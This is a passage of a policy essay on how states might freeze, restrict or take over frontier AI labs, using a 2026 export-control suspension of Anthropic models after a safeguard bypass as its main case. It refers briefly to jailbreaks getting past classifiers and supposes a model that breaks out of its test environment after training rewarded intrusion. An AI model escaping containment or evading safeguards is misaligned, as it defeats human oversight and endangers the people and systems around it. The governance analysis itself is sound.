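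As conditions of the restoration, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

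Published counts of the suspension's length range from two weeks to about three, partly because they measure different things:

- The licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Spencer Fane and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) use this figure.
- Fable 5 was offline for up to 19 days, because it returned on 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also gives 19 days, but for the period to 30 June, which is right only if both the first and last days count.
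- The government cleared Mythos 5 for its first approved users after 14 days. That fits the "two-week" standoff in the headline of Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), although Bove applies it to Fable 5.
- DW rounded up to about three weeks. Capacity counted 15 days on 29 June, when the true figure was 17.

### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic considered the order a misunderstanding and described the bypass as narrow. It later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary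 defender would ask. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, gave a very different account, which Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Another official told Axios that the government left other models alone because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

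That last argument is the government's best. Anthropic's comparison shows that this trick revealed nothing special, but a better one might get past the filters to Mythos's other capabilities, which weaker models can't match. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but conceded that someone probably would find one eventually.

The government's later explanations are less convincing. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says that centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

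Lawyers also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to treat the answer as a release of technology. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Some critics suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus accused Anthropic of describing its product as a munition until a government believed it (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

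### Hours to stop, weeks to restart

The order was neither a takeover nor a training halt, since Anthropic kept running itself and could go on training new models.

The episode is still the best available evidence of how quickly a state can stop a model's use. The government needed only one letter and didn't have to send any engineers. But Anthropic's staff turned the models off, because managers who feared prosecution told them to. If those employees had walked out when they read the letter, both models would have kept answering requests until officials found someone else who could turn them off. A custodian who plans to shut a service down on the first day should therefore do it before announcing anything that might make people resign.

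Even this orderly shutdown disrupted customers' work. Capacity reports that automated work stopped mid-task and that some businesses moved to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic could still direct users to Opus 4.8, but if the state had frozen the whole lab, customers would have had to turn to other providers.

Restarting took much more work. Anthropic and the government together trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, and reducing those errors required further work. Part of the 18 days went on politics, so the engineering may have taken less time. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, took over the negotiations from Dario Amodei, and Lutnick addressed the final letter to Brown. A state that wants technical cooperation may similarly do better dealing with a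 senior engineer whom both sides trust than with a chief executive it has quarrelled with in public.

A custodian could make the same repair during a freeze with service, since a classifier is a filter around the model. But the repair required people who knew how attackers phrase their requests and what the model could do. If a government had driven these people away, it might have been unable to meet its own condition for restoring the service.

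### When a nationality rule removes the staff

Export law applies more readily to a lab's employees than to its customers. Harvard Law Review makes an exception to its argument for staff who work directly with the weights, because they handle the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that a rule covering employees could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

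The rule mainly affects immigrants with temporary visas, because US export regulations exempt lawful permanent residents. It can also cover indirect access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that a foreign employee may reach a controlled model through an internal tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it.

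By the earlier measure, a nationality rule and ordinary resignations can together leave a team short of staff even if neither would alone. The hypothetical lab has 40 people who watch for misuse and repair flaws. It needs 20 of them and can find two substitutes. If a fifth of the 40 resigned, the remaining 32 would be more than enough. If the rule excluded half of the 40, the remaining 20 could still do the work. But if the rule excluded half and a fifth of the others then resigned, 16 would remain, and the team would be two people short even with its substitutes.

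Employees are likely to resign if the government doesn't explain its reasons. Nearly a week after the order, many Anthropic employees still had little idea why the government had imposed it, according to New York Times reporting relayed by NDTV. Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at US labs to return to China. Anthropic's headcount shows no mass departure, but it is in the thousands, so the loss of a few dozen specialists might not be noticeable.

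Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A custodian could put such an exemption in the first order and avoid losing two weeks. Exempting everyone would be careless if the state feared foreign spies, so officials could name the people they need, give them access only to what they are working on, and record what they do. The officials would have to ask the lab for the names beforehand, which might alert it to the takeover.

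A state that fully freezes a lab needs to exempt only a few people from strict nationality rules, for a few weeks. If it secures the weights while development continues, it has to exempt hundreds of researchers, many of whom must work with the weights every day. Strict nationality rules are therefore very hard to combine with continued frontier development at a lab with many foreign staff.

### Defenders who lose the model

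Freezing a model to prevent misuse can help attackers if defenders depend on the model. More than 80 security experts made this objection in an open letter two days after the June order, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quotes them as complaining that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Attackers can use other models, steal access or ignore the rules, while hospitals and banks have to obey them.

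The argument is strongest when the defenders have a head start. If a lab's model can find flaws that no other model can, its trusted users can repair them before attackers have anything comparable. Open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that is the head start, an 18-day suspension used up about a tenth of it, and a six-month freeze would use up nearly all of it.

Removing only the harmful part of the skill is also difficult. An engineer repairing a flaw often needs a working demonstration of how to exploit it, and a criminal can use the same demonstration. Moussouris argued that any fix for Amazon's finding would make the model less useful to defenders. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier support her argument, though the company hoped to reduce them.

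But Anthropic's own defence weakens the case for Fable 5. If older models could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could use them for the same work while Fable 5 was off. Fable 5's safeguards also blocked much security work. Mythos 5 was the greater loss because its approved users could use its full capabilities. The government restored it first, to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that officials had accepted part of the objection. Foreign defenders waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

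The defenders' case also depends on how quickly they can act. Repairing a widely used program may take days, but the owners of old hospital equipment or power stations may need years to install the repair. A model that finds thousands of flaws in such systems could help attackers more than defenders for a long time. The defenders' case is also only an argument for letting them use the model, since they don't need copies of the weights. The state can guard the weights as strictly as it likes while it lets vetted organisations send requests.

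### What vetted access requires

Vetted access keeps most of the defensive benefit, but it requires the lab's staff for as long as the service lasts. Officials can check a company's ownership and its employees' backgrounds without the lab's help, but somebody who knows the model has to judge whether an approved user's requests look like maintenance or preparation for an attack. Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that to control use, a company must monitor its users, judge their intentions and intervene.

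Project Glasswing shows how a short list of partners can grow. Herrera and Nolan report that it began in April 2026 with 12 partners and soon added about 40 US software companies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. The company then added about 50 more. Officials reportedly suspected one of the newcomers, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The expansion still damaged officials' trust, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

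Approving an organisation also lets in its contractors and anyone who steals their passwords, which is reportedly how an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in April. Vetted users often get a model with fewer safeguards, so monitoring has to catch what the filters would otherwise block.

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 give an idea of the work involved, although that model serves far more people. In the month before the model's release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. After the suspension, it set up a team to watch the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It also invited outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks.

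The invented lab would need the 11 people who identify copies and hand over accounts, perhaps 12 to run a smaller service, and all 20 who watch for misuse and repair flaws. That makes 43 people, about four times as many as a full freeze would need. The monitoring team has to stay as long as anyone is using the model, while the freeze teams can leave after the handover.

A government may be able to limit a model to vetted users without a takeover. At the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners, and officials approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objects that such requests are voluntary in name only after what happened to Anthropic, and that the administration has kept the framework behind them secret. It accepts that a president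 may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but calls for public rules and court review.

A takeover to prevent misuse is therefore hard to justify unless the managers defy such orders or can't enforce them. Theft is different because a lab may cooperate fully and still be unable to keep a hostile state out. In that case, the government could take custody of the weights at a secure site and let the company serve vetted users from there. It would then need the lab's inference engineers and abuse teams to work under military-style security. Many of their foreign colleagues would be shut out unless officials had arranged exemptions.

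## Takeovers driven by rivalry with China

Fear of an accident or theft gives a government reason to stop or restrict a lab's work. Rivalry with China can give it reason to want more of that work, but officials who cite China may want to keep American models out of Chinese hands, use existing models in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, or keep building better models than China does.

### Deny, use or stay ahead

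The table compares the staff each aim would require at the invented lab of 770 employees. The figure for military use is the 43 people needed to serve vetted users plus a guess of 12 more to adapt the models.

| Aim | What the state needs from the lab | New frontier models | Essential lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny China the models | Secure weights and control of accounts | No | 11 |
| Use existing models for defence | A running service and some retraining | No | About 55 |
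| Stay ahead of China | The whole research programme | Yes | 157 |

To deny China the models, the state has to guard the weights and keep Chinese users off any service that still runs, but it doesn't need to develop better models. Chinese developers will probably match a given model within a year whether or not they steal it, so denial works only for a limited time. Police and prosecutors are suited to much of this work. The US Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026, partly to protect American AI against misuse by foreign states, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

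Military use requires a service that works on secure networks and people who can adapt the model when it refuses legitimate work. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China, so the agency evidently wanted the lab's people as well as its model. Keeping this work going after a takeover would be a problem, but it depends on a few dozen specialists, and the state can sometimes buy a similar service from another lab.

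Staying ahead of China is the only goal here that requires continued frontier development, where the continuity problem is greatest. In the earlier example, the state would have to keep 84 per cent of the leading researchers.

Denying China the models can also conflict with staying ahead of it, because nationality rules that help with the first aim shut out researchers the lab needs for the second. If a government says only that it is taking over a lab "because of China", its officials still won't know which employees to keep.

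### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law.

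On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

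Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act and imposed it under two laws. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

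In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She also pointed out that, by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, the government had treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger.

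The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference to the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority thought the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

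On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

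Both rulings apply in the meantime. The California injunction blocks one designation, but the other designation lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### Which aim the Pentagon's demand served

The Pentagon demanded to use an existing Anthropic model for military purposes on its own terms. It did not ask Anthropic to guard the weights better or to build a stronger model.

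Meeting the demand would have taken very few engineers, because Anthropic's restrictions on military use were only contract terms that lawyers could have removed quickly. The company could not enforce the terms technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

Refusals that come from the model's training are harder to remove. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this. If Claude had refused to help with a weapon, a government that had driven out the post-training staff would have struggled to change the model's behaviour.

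The Pentagon's supporters reasonably worry about depending on a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the maker of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

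A takeover would not end that dependence, because the same employees would still have to train and update the model. If the government cannot trust them to sell it a model willingly, it has less reason to trust them to retrain one under compulsion.

The Pentagon also found it hard to do without the service. It banned contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors would accept his terms. If he was right, the government could get what it wanted by switching suppliers, which takes months but does not require running a lab.

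### The case for a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led effort to stay ahead in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected human-level AI around 2027 and superintelligence soon after, which would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought private labs were far too easy for Chinese spies to penetrate, and that no start-up should control such a weapon. He argued that a government project would provide proper security and a chain of command. It would also protect the US lead over China, which would allow the United States to slow down for a few months at the most dangerous stage to work on safety.

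Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be drawn in by 2027 or 2028. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with defence contractors than to an outright seizure, with the labs merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. His plan assumes that the researchers would agree to move, so it leaves much of the continuity problem unaddressed.

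In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. The programme would rely mainly on long-term contracts and funding for leading AI and cloud companies. This would give the labs' staff little reason to leave, but the companies would remain in charge.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that companies, the United States and its allies form a partnership to concentrate frontier training at a few highly secure sites. He argued that a joint project would be more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a single company or country. The project would start as a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, later absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Gradual growth would give researchers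 time to decide whether to join, but Belfield accepted that building his proposed institutions might take years or decades.

He also expected frontier training to cost more than almost any company could pay. That argument has weakened since 2024, because private labs have raised enormous sums. The security argument has held up better, since no lab can yet withstand a determined attack by a leading state.

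The main objection, made by jhallard, is that a takeover slows the lab it is meant to speed up, because key researchers leave or stop trying. The Cairo Review makes the same point about China, where a nationalised lab could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computing power. A state project in the US might also provoke China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that China would respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI, possibly by sabotaging it.

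Without taking over the labs, the state can supply most of what Aschenbrenner thought they lacked. It can pay for guarded buildings, share intelligence about spies, speed up power connections and give a lab priority for chips. A takeover also lets the state overrule managers, which helps when they refuse to protect the model weights but is much less useful when research is too slow.

### Washington's position since October 2026

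The US government has chosen to rely on private companies to keep its lead. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in superintelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

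The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first meeting the Force commissioned a study of AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, is building a system for labs to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports.

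Clayton has rejected a pause. Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says its development cannot be held back, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report published by iDNES.cz on 4 December.

On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the voluntary accord, and they agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should detect models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. These commitments do not let officials tell a lab what to train or which models to run.

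A shock could change the policy quickly. The Cairo Review lists four possible triggers for tighter American control: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. The government's aim would depend on the trigger. If the military depended on frontier models, the government would need a reliable service, while a Chinese breakthrough would increase pressure to build something better. The new reporting system addresses only the risk that officials learn of a training run too late, and it relies on the labs to report.

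### Why Beijing steers its labs

According to the Cairo Review, China's AI industry depends on young engineers, entrepreneurs, foreign research and fierce competition between firms, and a government seizure of the labs could damage all of these. The Review therefore finds it mostly misleading to assume, as American advocates of a takeover sometimes do, that China could seize its labs overnight and gain an advantage.

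Chinese policy reflects this concern. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and official plans promise better pay for talented people, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and access to computing power. State-owned companies build large computing platforms that private labs can use. The government can then influence a lab through its chips, contracts and the standards it has to meet, and avoid much of the continuity problem by leaving its managers and researchers in place.

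Even with this approach, controls that become too heavy may gradually discourage the experiments that produce better models. Officials might not notice, because there would be no mass resignation to alert them.

The article expects Beijing to consider harsher measures in five situations:

- an indispensable lab resists state guidance
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan
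- the United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities
- labs use foreign computing power or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable

Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing, more party officials inside the company and direct instructions. Formal nationalisation would come only if those failed.

China's caution weakens the argument that the United States must nationalise its labs to keep up. But each government may mistake the other's influence over its domestic labs for a secret weapons programme. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already read the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the US military. An American takeover would strengthen that impression, even if its purpose were to shut the lab down.

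### When an emergency and rivalry coincide

Suppose that an American lab's newest model has broken out of its test environment and a Chinese lab is only months behind. The US government would have reason to freeze the lab's work because of the breakout, but also reason to continue it to stay ahead of China.

How far a freeze sets the country back depends on how many labs the government stops. If it freezes only the leading lab, the country falls back to the level of the next American lab, which has typically been about seven weeks behind. If it stops every American lab, the country may lose its whole lead. Open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed the frontier by about seven months in early 2026, though Chinese labs might catch up more slowly with fewer new American models to copy.

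Freezing one lab therefore sets the country back much less than its rivalry with China might suggest, and even a government that cared a great deal about that rivalry could accept a freeze of a few weeks. But freezing one lab only helps if the danger is specific to that lab. If the accident came from a training method that all the labs use, another lab will soon face the same problem, and the government will have to choose between a national halt and another accident.

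### What a mutual halt would have to verify

Barnett argues that restraint would last only if China stopped too, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. States would agree to stop only if they could check that their rivals were complying. The table lists what they would have to verify.

| What states must verify | How they might check it | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
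| Where existing AI chips are | Supply records, satellite images, power use | Smuggled chips, secret military data centres |
| Where new chips go | Monitoring of the few factories that make them | Chip production spreading to more places |
| What the chips are doing | Monitoring that can tell training from inference, on-site inspectors | Tampering, or fear of tampering |
| What researchers are working on | Registers and regular interviews | Moves to uncooperative countries, research by AI |
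| That no state runs a secret programme | Access to classified sites, a watch on where top researchers go | Refusal to admit inspectors |

Some of these checks are more promising than others. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. There are also few leading researchers, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

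Military sites are the hardest to verify, because even a state that hides nothing may be unwilling to prove it by showing foreigners its classified data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. An AI agreement would be harder to verify, because inspectors could count missiles but a state could not prove that it had deleted a model.

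If neither side trusted the monitoring, both could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the machines had no power. This requires little new technology, so it suits an emergency better than devices that engineers haven't perfected yet. It would also shut down every service that ran on those chips, including those at hospitals and banks. Governments might accept that for days, but probably not for years.

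A takeover would make some of this easier. A custodian could open a frozen lab's data centres to inspectors without first having to persuade its managers. If the state kept the researchers on its payroll, inspectors could interview them to check that they had not joined a secret project. Laying them off would save money but make that check harder.

However, a rival would readily suspect a state-run lab of secret military work. The government could reduce this suspicion by putting a civilian agency in charge and inviting foreign observers before the freeze began to look permanent.

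Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, but might if they believed it was the only way to avoid a catastrophic race. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that AI needs safety measures. Before that, the Cairo Review expected talks between the two countries to help manage crises more than to limit what either side builds. A war would probably end any chance of a halt. In practice, a government facing an emergency would have to start a freeze alone and use the first weeks to ask the other country to match it.

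### Freezing one lab to strengthen another

A government could freeze the dangerous lab and give its chips and willing staff to a safer rival. This avoids the worst of the continuity problem, because the rival already has a working team. Any researchers who move add to that team, and nobody has to rebuild the first lab's systems.

Employees would be harder to move than chips. Some would refuse to work for a competitor they had chosen not to join. In the earlier example, investigators needed eight employees who could explain how training had shaped the dangerous model, and the receiving lab would probably want the same eight. The government should keep them on the investigation until it ends and guarantee them a job afterwards.

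The transfer could also recreate the danger at the receiving lab. If the first lab's training had rewarded a model for breaking into other systems, researchers who moved might use the same methods at their new employer. For the freeze to be effective, the state would have to keep the frozen weights out of the receiving lab and forbid it to train on the frozen model's answers.

Even with those rules, the receiving lab may soon build something just as capable, especially with the extra chips. The compromise works well when the first lab was careless and the second is not. But if the capability itself is dangerous, the government would be helping to recreate the emergency at the second lab.

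### A freeze that becomes a development programme

A government might freeze a lab during an emergency, then restart it a few months later because China is catching up. The government would suddenly need more of the lab's staff, after many of them had left.

At the hypothetical lab, a full freeze needs 11 insiders. The teams that train, post-train and design new models start with 140 specialists and need 101 in total. The table shows how many specialists the government would lack when it changed its goal, after using the seven substitutes assumed earlier.

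| When the goal changes | Shortage if 5% leave each month | Shortage if 20% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 0 | 2 |
| After 6 months | 5 | 57 |
| After 12 months | 20 | 84 |

The lower rate assumes that the state pays people well to stay while they have little to do. A government that planned only a freeze would have no reason to spend that money, so its rate would probably be closer to the higher one. For the first six months, the freeze would seem to be going well because the government would still have the few people it needed to guard the weights.

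The table probably understates the problem, because a freeze also changes who stays. Researchers who most want to build new models have the strongest reason to join a rival. The remaining staff may have stayed because they agreed with the freeze, and some would resign when the state asked them to start again. If a quarter of the remaining specialists left for that reason after six months, the shortage in the best case would rise from 5 to 19. The lab would then have to recruit for a programme that had just lost staff over its purpose, while teaching everyone the methods competitors had developed during the freeze.

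If the government announced at the start that it might restart the lab's work, that would help it keep employees who wanted to continue building AI, but it would put off those who wanted a real halt. It would also make a mutual halt with China harder, since China would have little reason to stop while an American state lab was waiting to resume. A promise never to restart would have the opposite effects, but few would believe it if the government kept a full research team on the payroll.

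Switching from development to a freeze is much easier than the reverse, because a lab with enough people to build new models also has enough to secure the existing ones. A government unsure of its goal could halt training and keep the specialists for a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, while it investigates the emergency and sounds out China. Before the researchers make other plans, it would have to decide whether the lab will build models again.
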